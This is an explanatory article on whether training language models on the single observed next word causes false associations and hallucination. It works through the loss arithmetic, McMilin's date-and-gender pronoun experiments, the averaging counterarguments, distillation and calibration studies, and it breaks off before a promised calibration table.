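# Does training on the single observed next word teach language models false associations and hallucination?

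## How a language model learns from the observed next word

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text. It writes by choosing one word after another from those probabilities. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model to predict each word from the words before it in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At every position, the training procedure compares the prediction with only the word that actually came next in the text. Researchers disagree about whether this way of scoring teaches models false associations and leads them to state invented facts. Much of the disagreement depends on arithmetic simple enough to do by hand.

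### Tokens and probabilities

A language model predicts tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, as words or parts of words. Most English tokens correspond roughly to words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. The German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy, for example, has 12 words but 27 tokens. The examples below use common English words and treat each as one token.

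The text so far is the context. From it the model's neural network computes a score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can produce. Scores can be any size and can be negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities by raising the constant $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Here $u_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $p_i$ its probability. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a four-word toy vocabulary and the context "So long and thanks for". Scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The probabilities add up to 1, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

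### The gold token and the log loss

The gold token is the token that actually comes next in the training text. Nobody has to label it because the text already contains it at every position, which makes training on trillions of tokens feasible. Standard training represents the gold token as a one-hot target, a list with a 1 for the gold token and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary.

A soft target spreads the total probability of 1 over several tokens. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) describes several ways to make one. Label smoothing mixes the one-hot target with a little probability for every token in the vocabulary, and distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model's token probabilities, but ordinary pretraining uses neither method.

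The training loss measures how far the prediction lies from the target. Its name is cross-entropy, or log loss, and for any target $t$ it is

$$L = -\sum_i t_i \log p_i$$

With a one-hot target, every term in the cross-entropy sum except the gold token's is multiplied by zero, so the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the gold token. If that probability is 1, the loss is 0. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. The loss at a single position does not depend on how the model divided the remaining probability between sensible alternatives and nonsense.

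### One training step with numbers

For example, after "The nurse said that", a model might assign probability 0.6 to "she", 0.3 to "he" and 0.1 to "they". (A real model would leave some probability for thousands of other tokens.) If the next word in the text is "he", the loss is $-\log 0.3$, or about 1.20.

To reduce the loss, the training procedure needs to know how it would change if each score rose slightly. That is the gradient. Writing the softmax into the loss gives $L = \log \sum_j e^{u_j} - u_{\text{gold}}$, and differentiating with respect to any one score gives

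$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i} = p_i - t_i$$

The gradient on each score is the predicted probability minus the target. The open textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes it as the difference between the probability the model assigned and what actually happened. Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a score with a positive gradient goes down.

| Token | Probability | One-hot target | Gradient | Push on the score | Probability after one full step |
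|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.6 | 0 | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0.32 |
| he | 0.3 | 1 | −0.7 | +0.7 | 0.59 |
| they | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.09 |

The last column adds the whole push to each score and applies the softmax again. Real training steps are far smaller. With a hundredth of the push, the probability of "he" would go from 0.300 to 0.303.

"She" and "they" fit the sentence as well as "he" does, but training pushes both down. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the mechanism in terms of reward. The log loss rewards only the observed token, and the softmax forces the competing tokens down because the probabilities must sum to one. The paper calls this uniform suppression, which is imprecise. The push on a wrong token equals the probability the model gave it, so the alternative the model rated highest is pushed down hardest. "She" gets six times the push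 that "they" does, while an absurd continuation with a probability of 0.0001 barely moves.

If the next word had been "she", the same formula would have raised its score by 0.4 and lowered the scores of "he" by 0.3 and "they" by 0.1, for a loss of 0.51. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) derives the formula for both one-hot and soft targets. If the target were 0.5 for "she", 0.4 for "he" and 0.1 for "they", the score of "she" would go down by 0.1, "he" would go up by 0.1 and "they" would stay the same. The updates at a position stop once the prediction matches the target, which for a one-hot target requires the gold token to have all the probability.

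The network computes the scores afresh from its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, so training cannot edit the scores one by one. Instead, training sends the gradient back through the network and changes the weights, averaging over many positions at once. Because the network uses the same weights in every context, a correction after "The nurse said that" can also make the prediction after "The doctor said that" better or worse.

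### Teacher forcing

After scoring this prediction, the procedure moves one token to the right. Although the model rated "she" highest, the next context is "The nurse said that he" because the original text has "he". In this method, called teacher forcing, the context during training always consists of the true earlier tokens, never the model's own predictions.

Jurafsky and Martin compare pretraining to a guessing game that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used to study how much information English carries. A player guesses a hidden passage letter by letter and learns the right letter after each miss. In Shannon's example, the player guessed THE without help, had to be told the first three letters of ROOM, and then guessed the M. A wrong guess did not make later guesses worse, because the player always continued from the correct text.

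That protection ends when the model writes on its own. Each token it produces joins the context for the next one, and there is no original text to correct it. If the model gives the wrong birthplace for someone, it writes the rest of the paragraph with that error in its context.

### Choosing a word

The output depends on the probabilities and on how the program picks a token from them, which the developer or user chooses. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. After "The nurse said that", it would produce "she" every time, even though the probability of "she" is only 60%. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would produce "he" about 30% of the time.

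Jurafsky and Martin write that greedy decoding produces generic and often repetitive text, while plain sampling produces weird sentences because the vocabulary contains many odd tokens that are individually improbable but together get picked fairly often. A common compromise is to divide every score by a number, called the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 changes the nurse probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature close to 0 is nearly the same as greedy decoding. So a model can have accurate probabilities for pronouns and still write as though every nurse were a woman. An experimenter who looks only at the output cannot tell whether this happened or training got the probabilities wrong.

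### Base models and fine-tuning

Next-word training on the large general corpus is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering questions. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce an early case in which a user asked the model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and it replied with a similar request about gravity. That reply is a reasonable way to continue a list of such requests.

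Fine-tuning trains a base model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts or answers. To make an assistant, developers usually start with instruction tuning, which uses tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions paired with responses. The model still learns by predicting tokens one by one against one-hot targets, but only the response tokens count towards the loss.

Two further stages often follow, and both judge whole responses rather than individual words. In preference alignment, people or other models rank alternative responses, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, training rewards responses that a program can confirm are correct, such as answers to mathematics problems. A fault in a finished chatbot may therefore come from pretraining, any later stage or the decoding rule. A base model shows more clearly what next-word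 prediction alone has taught.

### Four terms for what can go wrong

A spurious correlation is an association that holds in the training data but does not determine the answer in a particular case. For example, a man called Giovanni was probably born in Italy, but he could have been born elsewhere. A shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on such a correlation instead of the information that determines the answer. A model uses a shortcut if it gives Giovanni's birthplace as Italy when his biography, two lines earlier in the context, lists it as Buenos Aires.

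Predicting "she" after "The nurse said that" can be a shortcut or a sound prediction, depending on the context. Jurafsky and Martin give a similar sentence, "The professor said that he", and warn that repeated exposure to such text might lead a model to associate professors only with male pronouns. But nothing in "The nurse said that" determines the pronoun. If 60% of such sentences in the training text continue with "she", then 0.6 is the correct prediction of that text, even if the text is biased. The model is taking a shortcut if an earlier sentence has introduced the nurse as a man named David and the model still rates "she" as most likely.

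*Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines hallucination as fluent, grammatical output that is factually inaccurate or lacks support from external evidence. One of its examples is an answer that names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Fluent errors are harder to catch than the obvious nonsense that early language models often produced. The definition also covers true statements that have no support in the source the model was meant to use, but most of the dispute over next-word training concerns false ones.

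Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she announced a 70% chance of rain. Similarly, if a model is well calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Even a perfectly calibrated model that always gives its most likely answer will therefore be wrong in 30% of those cases. A model can also be calibrated about the next token without being calibrated about facts, because the most likely next word in a text may be part of a false statement.

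### The dispute

*Beyond Tokens* (Zheng, Shani, Iyer, Somani and colleagues, 2026) objects that the log loss treats other words that would fit the context as errors. Critics argue more broadly that such training rewards shortcuts, which later lead the model to invent facts. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) stresses that the same context recurs with different next words. Defenders argue that the opposing updates therefore average out to the right probabilities, and they attribute hallucination to rare facts, skewed data, and tests that reward guessing.

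## The case that one observed word is too little to learn from

The critics' argument leads from the log loss to invented facts in four steps:

1. Several words would fit the context, but the loss credits only the observed one, and training pushes the others down.
2. Many positions are underspecified, meaning that the preceding words do not determine what comes next.
3. At an underspecified position, the model can still lower its loss with any cue that correlates with the next word in the training texts, such as a name, a date or a place.
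4. When the model later writes on its own, it has to put some word there. The cue decides which word, and the result reads as a statement of fact.

A biography might begin "Ilse Brandt was born in Vienna". Nothing before "Vienna" gives her birthplace. But people with German names are often born in German-speaking cities, so a model that gives those cities a higher probability after German names has a lower loss on average. If someone later asks where a different Ilse Brandt, from Chicago, was born, the model may answer "Vienna". *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) tests this kind of error with synthetic surnames.

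### Who holds which step

Few critics defend the full claim that training on the single observed word teaches false associations and so leads to hallucination. Zheng and Shani object to crediting only the observed word. In their example, a base model gave "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each after "practice the following sun", and training on the observed word, "safety", lowered the probability of "protection". Iyer and colleagues make the same objection about "mom" and "mother". Zheng and Shani make no claim about hallucination, and Iyer and colleagues warn that models trained with their own alternative might hallucinate too.

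Synonyms are a poor guide to the birthplace problem. Replacing "safety" with "protection" leaves a sentence with nearly the same meaning and just as true, so lowering a synonym's probability makes the model's wording less varied. "Vienna" and "Hamburg" both fit after "Ilse Brandt was born in", but at most one of them is true. To explain hallucination, the critics need positions where the possible continuations contradict each other and the context does not settle which is right.

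In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) link the one-hot target directly to hallucination. Their example is "The student did well in", which could continue with "physics", "maths", "assignments" or "arts". They argue that crediting only "physics" makes a model overconfident, and that an overconfident model invents things when the context is ambiguous. They also cite the principle of maximum entropy, which says that someone with partial information should adopt the most spread-out probabilities that fit it. A one-hot target has no spread. They are treating each target as a complete description of what could have come next, while defenders of one-hot training treat it as one observation among many.

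Alansari and Luqman accept the last two steps. In their survey, they list shortcut learning among the causes of hallucination that arise in pretraining. They also point out that the usual training loss has no explicit penalty for factual errors, so a model may confidently fill in missing information with whatever is statistically likely. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), another survey, describes a growing view that the failures of language models are symptoms of structural problems with next-word prediction. But one of its main criticisms is a different one, that the most likely next token need not begin the most likely sentence.

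None of these works explains in detail how an underspecified position produces a false association. Emily McMilin, an independent researcher, offered an explanation in two papers in 2022 and a fuller one at the AAAI conference in 2024. The models she tested are now old, but her account is still useful because it connects the middle steps of the argument.

### Correlations of last resort

McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, observes that many words may suit a user's purpose while only one minimises the training loss. She calls a task unspecified if nothing in the text causes the answer. The pronoun in "The engineer said that ___ would need more time" is unspecified, but adding "female" before "engineer" would specify it.

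This separates McMilin's subject from ordinary shortcuts, where the text contains the answer but some other feature is easier to learn. If a model writes "he" for the female engineer because most engineers in its training texts are men, it has failed to use the word "female". Without that word, the sentence doesn't give the engineer's gender. She calls the correlations that a model learns in such cases a "method of last resort".

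The associations that shortcuts rely on also tend to be at least roughly true outside the training data. An image model that recognises cows by the grass around them is usually right, because cows often stand on grass. McMilin looked for an association that is false outside the training data, and chose the one between gender and date. Teenagers in 1953 were about as likely to be girls as teenagers in 2001, so the year should not affect the pronoun.

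She could not inspect the training data of most models, so she presumes that it contained unspecified positions. She finds this especially plausible near the beginning of a text, where the model has little context. Such positions almost certainly exist, but the study does not measure how common they are.

### How selection links date and gender

McMilin (2022), in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*, argues that a model can learn a link between date and gender, even if the two are unrelated, because its training texts are a selection. The paper asks the reader to guess the gender of a random person born in 1801. Either guess is equally good. But if the person has a Wikipedia page, "he" is the better guess, because women in 1801 had less access to the kind of life that gets someone into an encyclopedia. For a person born in 2001, "he" has a smaller advantage. A human reader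 can compare Wikipedia with what they know of the world, but a model trained only on the selected texts has no other source to compare them with.

An invented example shows why training would encourage the link between birth year and pronoun. Suppose an encyclopedia has 100 biographies of people born in 1801, of whom 90 are men, and 100 of people born in 2001, of whom 60 are men. A model that ignores the year does best by giving "he" a probability of 0.75, for an average loss of 0.56. A model that uses the year can give "he" 0.9 for the earlier group and 0.6 for the later one, which lowers the average loss to 0.50. The year does help predict the pronoun in these biographies, but the model would be wrong to apply the same probabilities to people in general.

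McMilin's toy causal model turns this into equations. It has no words in it, only numbers:

$$G = 10\,\varepsilon_1, \qquad W = 5\,\varepsilon_2$$

$$\text{keep the example if } W + G + \varepsilon_3 > 20$$

$$X = W + \gamma G + \varepsilon_4, \qquad Y = \gamma X + G + \varepsilon_5$$

$G$ stands for gender, $W$ for something unrelated to gender, such as the date, $X$ for the text, and $Y$ for the pronoun. Each $\varepsilon$ is an independent random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The middle rule selects which examples to keep. McMilin says it keeps about 5% of them, though the equations give just under 4%.

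$W$ and $G$ are uncorrelated before selection. But the lower an example's $W$, the higher its $G$ must be to pass the threshold, so the equations imply a correlation of about −0.69 among the examples that remain. Statisticians call this collider bias. Similarly, if a college admits only people who are good at sport or mathematics, its athletes will tend to be worse at mathematics than its other students, even if the two talents are unrelated in the population.

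The number $\gamma$ controls whether the text specifies the answer. With $\gamma = 0$, the text carries no information about gender, and selection moves the correlation between text and pronoun from 0 to about −0.66. With $\gamma = 1$, the text does carry that information, and the same selection moves the correlation only from 0.97 to 0.85. So selection creates a false association when the text doesn't specify gender, and has much less effect when it does.

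McMilin also argues that rebalancing the selected texts cannot remove the link, because in the unspecified case the text and pronoun are connected only through the selection. Recovering the true probabilities would take further assumptions or outside data, such as census figures.

### The pronoun tests

To look for the link in real models, McMilin wrote sentences that mention only that a person existed at some time or place, such as "In 1953, ___ was a teenager" and "In Mali, ___ will be an adult". The longer preprint of *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks* (2022), which she later extended, describes how she combined ten verb forms, six stages of life, and either 30 dates or 20 countries to make 3,000 sentences. The dates run from 1801 to 2001, and the countries are the bottom ten and top ten in the World Economic Forum's ranking for gender equality. She left out old age because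 women outnumber men among the elderly in many countries.

The AAAI paper covers models from BERT to GPT-3.5. Unlike GPT-3, BERT and its relative RoBERTa fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it, but their training also counts only the original word as correct. The GPT models needed an instruction, such as a request for "the gendered pronoun missing in this sentence". That wording discourages "they", so the test measures which gender a model favors when asked for a gendered answer.

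In McMilin (2022), *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, BERT, RoBERTa and the GPT models generally gave female pronouns more probability for later dates and for countries with better equality rankings. The correlation between date and the probability of a female pronoun exceeded 0.75 for both BERT and RoBERTa. The instructions alone cannot explain the pattern, since these two models received none.

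The models with known sizes spanned a factor of 1,000 in their number of weights, and the link was not consistently weaker in the larger ones. This fits McMilin's explanation, because a bigger network trained on the same selection of texts still has only those texts to learn from. Instruction tuning and preference alignment had a larger effect than size, so the later GPT models are less direct evidence about next-word pretraining.

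### Detecting an underspecified sentence

McMilin then used the false link to detect underspecified sentences. If putting "In 1901" or "In 2016" before a sentence changes the predicted pronoun, the sentence probably gave the model no better evidence for choosing one. She measured the difference between the pronoun's probabilities with the earliest and the latest date, and classed a sentence as underspecified if the difference was more than 0.5 percentage points. She chose this threshold for convenience and did not tune it.

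She tried this on an extended version of Winogender, a benchmark of sentences about people in 60 occupations. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun refers to the man. In "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", it refers to the doctor, whose gender the sentence does not give. Changing the date moved RoBERTa-large's prediction by 0.1 points in the first sentence and 14 points in the second.

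Balanced accuracy, in the table below, is the average of the share of underspecified sentences that the test flagged and the share of specified sentences that it correctly did not flag. Random guessing would score 50%. The simplified sentences mention only one person.

| Model | Underspecified sentences caught | Specified sentences left alone | Balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on simplified sentences |
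|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 79% | 89% | 84% | 57% |
| GPT-3 | 69% | 52% | 60% | 72% |
| GPT-3.5, instruction-tuned | 74% | 95% | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5, preference-aligned | 71% | 74% | 73% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 100% | 62% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo Preview | 47% | 93% | 70% | 86% |

The two best models scored roughly 84%, the figure McMilin highlights. GPT-3 scored 60%, and its result matters more for the dispute over next-word training because it is the only base model in the table that learned purely by predicting the next word. Its predictions shifted with the date in nearly half of the sentences that did specify the pronoun. In the toy model, the effect mostly disappears when the task is specified. That separation between specified and unspecified tasks therefore appears in some real models, but only faintly in GPT-3.

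The GPT-4 rows come from the extended preprint. The date did not affect GPT-4's output on any specified sentence, and it affected only a quarter of the others. McMilin suspects that the newer models had seen the well-known Winogender sentences in training, which could have weakened the link. She also found that these models gave more probability to gender-neutral pronouns.

### From a gap in the text to a statement

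A shift in a pronoun's probability is quite different from an invented fact. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) comes a little closer to showing hallucination. It finds that recent models rely on links between sentence structure and subject area, but has only preliminary results on whether this leads to hallucination. It treats its explanation for GPT-4o and Llama 4 as speculative because it has no confirmation that they were trained on the collection of instructions behind the suspected link.

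Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested what newer models do when information is missing, though they did not repeat McMilin's experiment with dates. In one part of the study, five models with downloadable weights, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, completed sentences about workers. The models wrote "she" 117 times and "he" once for nurses, and "he" 73 times and "she" once for engineers. But in 74% of all completions they used "they" or no pronoun. The critics are right that a model has to produce some token, but it can often produce one that leaves the missing information unspecified. Sadi and colleagues add that regularly writing "they" hides the association without removing it.

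The other part used 142 factual questions, each asked in a complete version and in one that omitted the person or thing it was about. For instance, the question of which tribe Geronimo led became a question about "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined to answer in 34% of the incomplete cases and answered the rest. Of those answers, 52% were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Three quarters of all wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions mentioned the missing context or named the person or thing the model had assumed.

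This is good evidence that models often respond to missing information with a plain statement. We cannot tell from it whether a correlated cue supplied the content, as the critics' third step requires, or whether one-hot targets contributed. All five models had been fine-tuned and were instructed to answer "accurately and concisely". Sadi and colleagues did not test mechanisms, and they link the guessing to evaluations that give no credit for declining to answer.

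### Whether the one-hot target is the cause

McMilin's experiments support the middle step of the critics' argument. They show that models can pick up a cue with no real bearing on the answer, and that in some models the cue has the most effect where the text leaves the answer open. But McMilin did not compare models trained on the same texts with different targets, which would be needed to show that the one-hot target is to blame.

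Her own explanation does not depend on a one-hot target either, because the toy model has none and produces the false link through selection alone. In the encyclopedia example, suppose the target for every person born in 1801 were 0.9 for "he" and 0.1 for "she", instead of the one pronoun in the text. Each fitting word would then get its share of credit, but the model would still learn the same link between year and gender.

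One of her early checks also points to the data. RoBERTa's training texts included web pages that users had shared on Reddit, and BERT's did not. McMilin tested whether the names of Reddit forums affected the predicted pronoun, and found an effect in BERT only a fifth to a tenth as large as in RoBERTa, even though both models train on the one observed word. The check is rough, as she says, since it compares only two models and some forum topics are not gender-neutral.

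McMilin comes closest to comparing training methods with BART and UL2, two model families that learn to repair text damaged in several different ways. They had the weakest links between date and gender. She speculates that their varied training leaves fewer positions underspecified, but notes that the models also differ in architecture and amount of training data. They also gave gendered pronouns little probability overall, which makes a weak link hard to interpret. Their training still uses the original words as one-hot targets, so if it does help, the reason may be that the model has more context to predict from.

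## The case that observed words average out to the right probabilities

Critics start from a single training step, which raises the probability of the observed word and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. Defenders of next-word training reply that a model goes through an enormous number of such steps. "The nurse said that" occurs many times in a large body of text, followed by different words, and the model's final probabilities depend on the combined effect of all these steps.

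### Adding up the pushes

Suppose the phrase occurs 100 times in the training texts, followed by "she" 60 times, "he" 30 times and "they" 10 times, and a model already gives these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each time "she" comes next, training gives its score a push of +0.4. The other 40 times, training gives it a push of −0.6. The 60 upward pushes add up to +24 and the 40 downward pushes to −24, so they cancel. The pushes on the other two words also cancel, with totals of 21 in each direction for "he" and 9 for "they". Every update lowers the scores of two acceptable words, but as long as the steps are small, the hundred updates together leave the model where it was.

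If the model instead starts with 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the same hundred occurrences push the score of "she" down by 20 in total, and push "he" up by 15 and "they" up by 5. A hundred exposures to a soft target of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would produce exactly the same totals.

The general result takes only a few lines. Let $q_i$ be the probability that token $i$ comes next after a given context, in the kind of text the model trains on. The one-hot target has its 1 in place $i$ with probability $q_i$, so the average of all the one-hot targets is $q$ itself. Putting that average into the log loss gives

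$$\mathbb{E}[L] = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i = \underbrace{-\sum_i q_i \log q_i}_{H(q)} + \underbrace{\sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i}}_{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The first term, $H(q)$, is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next word is even to someone who knows the true probabilities. No model can reduce it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from predicting $p$ when the truth is $q$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $p = q$. The average gradient on each score is

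$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_i}\right] = p_i - q_i$$

Training on the soft target $q$ gives the same average loss, average gradient and minimum as training on the observed words. The average losses of four possible models on the nurse sentences are as follows.

| "she" | "he" | "they" | Average loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
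| 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.96 |

This replies directly to Nguyen and colleagues, who argued that a one-hot target makes a model overconfident because the target has no spread. The overconfident model in the last row does worst by far. The targets differ from one example to the next, so the model can keep its loss low only by spreading its probability in the same proportions as the observed words. A completely even spread would also give a higher loss, because "she" is six times as common as "they".

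The result also extends from words to whole answers. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the answer's log loss is the sum of the tokens' log losses. A model with the right probabilities at every step therefore also has the right probabilities for complete answers. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) similarly argue that next-word training can capture structure well beyond the next word.

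All of this describes the minimum of the average loss, which a real model may not reach. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, list the usual conditions: enough training data, a network flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, and training that finds the best weights. Having enough data is the hardest condition to meet.

### Contexts that occur only once

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible sequences of ten tokens, while a large training corpus has about $10^{13}$ tokens. Most of those sequences are gibberish, but even in real text, a passage of a few dozen words rarely occurs twice, apart from quotations, set phrases and copied pages. Short contexts do recur with different next words, as Thrampoulidis stresses, but a model predicting the thousandth word of an article has almost certainly never seen the preceding 999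 words together.

If a context occurs only once, followed by "he", the best fit to that observation alone is a probability of 1 for "he". The averaging therefore has to take place across different contexts that the network treats alike, such as "The nurse on the night shift said that" and "A nurse at the clinic told reporters that". If the network computes nearly the same internal numbers for both, the training updates from both add up as though the two contexts were one. The network then learns the average of $q$ over all the contexts it groups together.

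So the probabilities a network learns depend heavily on how it groups contexts. Imagine 100 different nurse sentences, each of which occurs once. In 20 of them, an earlier sentence has introduced the nurse as a man, and the next word is always "he". The other 80 continue with "she" 60 times, "he" 10 times and "they" 10 times. A network that ignores the earlier sentence puts all 100 in one group and gives "she" a probability of 0.6 in each, including the 20 where "she" never follows. This shortcut has an average loss of 0.90, while a network that uses the earlier sentence can reduce the loss to 0.59.

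In this example, the model lowers its loss by dropping the shortcut, but the reduction is smaller if the deciding information is rare. If only one of the 100 sentences had introduced the nurse as a man, with the overall totals unchanged, using that information would lower the average loss by just 0.01. Training might never make such a small improvement when larger ones are available elsewhere. A soft target would offer the same small reduction on average, so the problem is how rarely the text includes information that corrects the shortcut.

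Liu and colleagues give some reason to expect that networks group contexts sensibly. In their mathematical model, hidden concepts, such as a topic or a sentiment, generate both the context and the next word. They prove that, under certain conditions, the network's internal numbers for a context approximate a linear function of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given that context. Contexts that suggest the same concepts would then have similar internal numbers. Their experiments with simulated data and with the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek model families were consistent with the theory. However, the proof assumes that the model has already learned the true next-word probabilities, so it cannot show that training on a finite corpus achieves this. A concept in this sense may also be a stereotype, if the texts fit it.

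### Noise in the one-hot target

The one-hot target is right on average, but each target is a very noisy sample. The entry for token $i$ is 1 with probability $q_i$ and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $q_i$ and its variance is $q_i(1-q_i)$. The variance is 0.24 for "she", 0.21 for "he" and 0.09 for "they". The gradient has the same variance, because it differs from the target only by the model's prediction. If the target were $q$, the variance at this context would be zero.

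This noise can create a false association by chance. Suppose ten of the nurse sentences mention Tuesday, and the day doesn't affect the pronoun. The chance that at least eight of the ten continue with "she" is about one in six. If that happened, a network that treated those ten sentences as a separate group would learn that "she" is more likely when a sentence about a nurse mentions Tuesday. If every target had been 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the ten sentences would have shown no such link. The critics are therefore right that observed words can mislead a network in a way that richer targets would not.

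The mechanism weakens quickly with more data. Among 1,000 sentences that mention Tuesday, the share followed by "she" would almost certainly lie between 55% and 65%. So chance links should mainly affect cues that appear only a few times, including many personal names. McMilin's link between date and gender comes instead from how the texts were selected. It is part of $q$ itself, so more text selected in the same way would not weaken it.

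Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A statistical perspective on distillation*, made noise the centre of an explanation for why distillation works. They imagine a "Bayes teacher" that supplies the true probabilities as targets, and show that it lowers the variance of the loss the student is trying to minimise. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows directly from the law of total variance. If $c$ is the context,

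$$\mathrm{Var}(L) = \mathrm{Var}_c\big(\mathbb{E}[L \mid c]\big) + \mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}(L \mid c)\big]$$

The first term comes from which contexts happen to be in the training set, and the second from which word happens to follow each one. Using the true probabilities as targets removes the second term. For a model that gives the nurse pronouns their correct probabilities, the second term is about 0.32, so the loss at a single occurrence typically differs from its average of 0.90 by more than 0.5.

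Nobody knows the true probabilities of English text, so a real teacher can only approximate them, and its errors do not average out. Menon and colleagues describe this as a tradeoff between bias and variance. Suppose a teacher always gives "she" a probability of 0.7 when the truth is 0.6. Its squared error is 0.01 however often the student sees the context. If the student instead uses the share of "she" among $n$ observed words, the expected squared error is $0.24/n$, which is larger than the teacher's when $n$ is below 24 and smaller when $n$ is above 24. A slightly wrong teacher therefore helps in rare contexts but hurts in common ones.

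By the same reasoning, the best teacher is not necessarily the one that picks the right answer most often. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026), a review, stresses the importance of how closely the teacher's probabilities match the true ones. A teacher that gave "she" 0.95 would make the same best guess as one that gave it 0.6, but it would give the student far worse probabilities to learn from. The analysis by Menon and colleagues covers classification in general, so experiments on distillation are needed to show whether language models benefit in practice.

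### What training selects when several solutions fit

Many different settings of a large network's weights can often fit the training data equally well, but they may give different predictions for new text. Thrampoulidis studied which of these settings training reaches when it uses gradient descent, the basic method of moving weights against the gradient. To make the question manageable, he kept the network's internal numbers for each context fixed and trained only the last layer, which turns those numbers into scores.

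He found that among the tokens that followed a context in training, the difference between any two scores settles at the logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. After "The nurse said that", the score of "she" ends up 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) above that of "he" and 1.79 (the logarithm of 6) above that of "they". The softmax turns these differences back into probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as the defenders' argument predicts.

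Training drives the probability of every token that never followed the context toward zero. The softmax cannot produce a probability of exactly zero, so the weights keep growing indefinitely, in the direction that separates the tokens seen after each context from the unseen ones by the widest margin.

Zheng and Shani's complaint about "protection" is reasonable in this situation. If "safety" is the only word that follows "practice the following sun" in the training set, a model that fits the set exactly will give "protection" almost no probability. Other texts in which "protection" comes next would raise that probability. A large pretraining corpus probably contains some, but a small fine-tuning set may not. The averaging argument is therefore much stronger for pretraining than for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples.

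The theorem covers only data that the last layer can fit exactly, and it implies little about new contexts. In real language models, the internal numbers also change during training, and developers normally stop training well before an exact fit. Measuring these models' probabilities gives better evidence about them.

### Are base models calibrated about meanings?

Earlier studies had found that base models are often calibrated about single tokens, such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Longer answers are harder to check because different strings of tokens can have the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are calibrated once answers with the same meaning count as one.

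The Apple researchers asked a model each question 50 times, with five worked examples in the prompt. They sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged, and grouped them by meaning, in most cases with the help of another language model. They took the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 samples as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, for instance, the confidence was 70%. They then compared these confidences with the share of correct answers.

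The questions came from four sets, with up to 10,000 from each. GSM8K has school mathematics problems, OpenMathInstruct-2 has mostly competition problems, TriviaQA has trivia, and SimpleQA has factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 and 72 billion weights. There were more than 650 evaluations, which covered base and instruction-tuned versions and different styles of answer.

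Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered immediately, in either a few words or a full sentence. Even models with a billion weights or fewer were well calibrated, and the more accurate models were no better calibrated than the less accurate ones. A weak model can be calibrated by being unsure, so we can infer little from this finding about how much a model knows. But it contradicts the claim that training on one-hot targets inevitably makes a model overconfident.

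The table gives the calibration error of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2. Calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.02 means a gap of about two percentage points.

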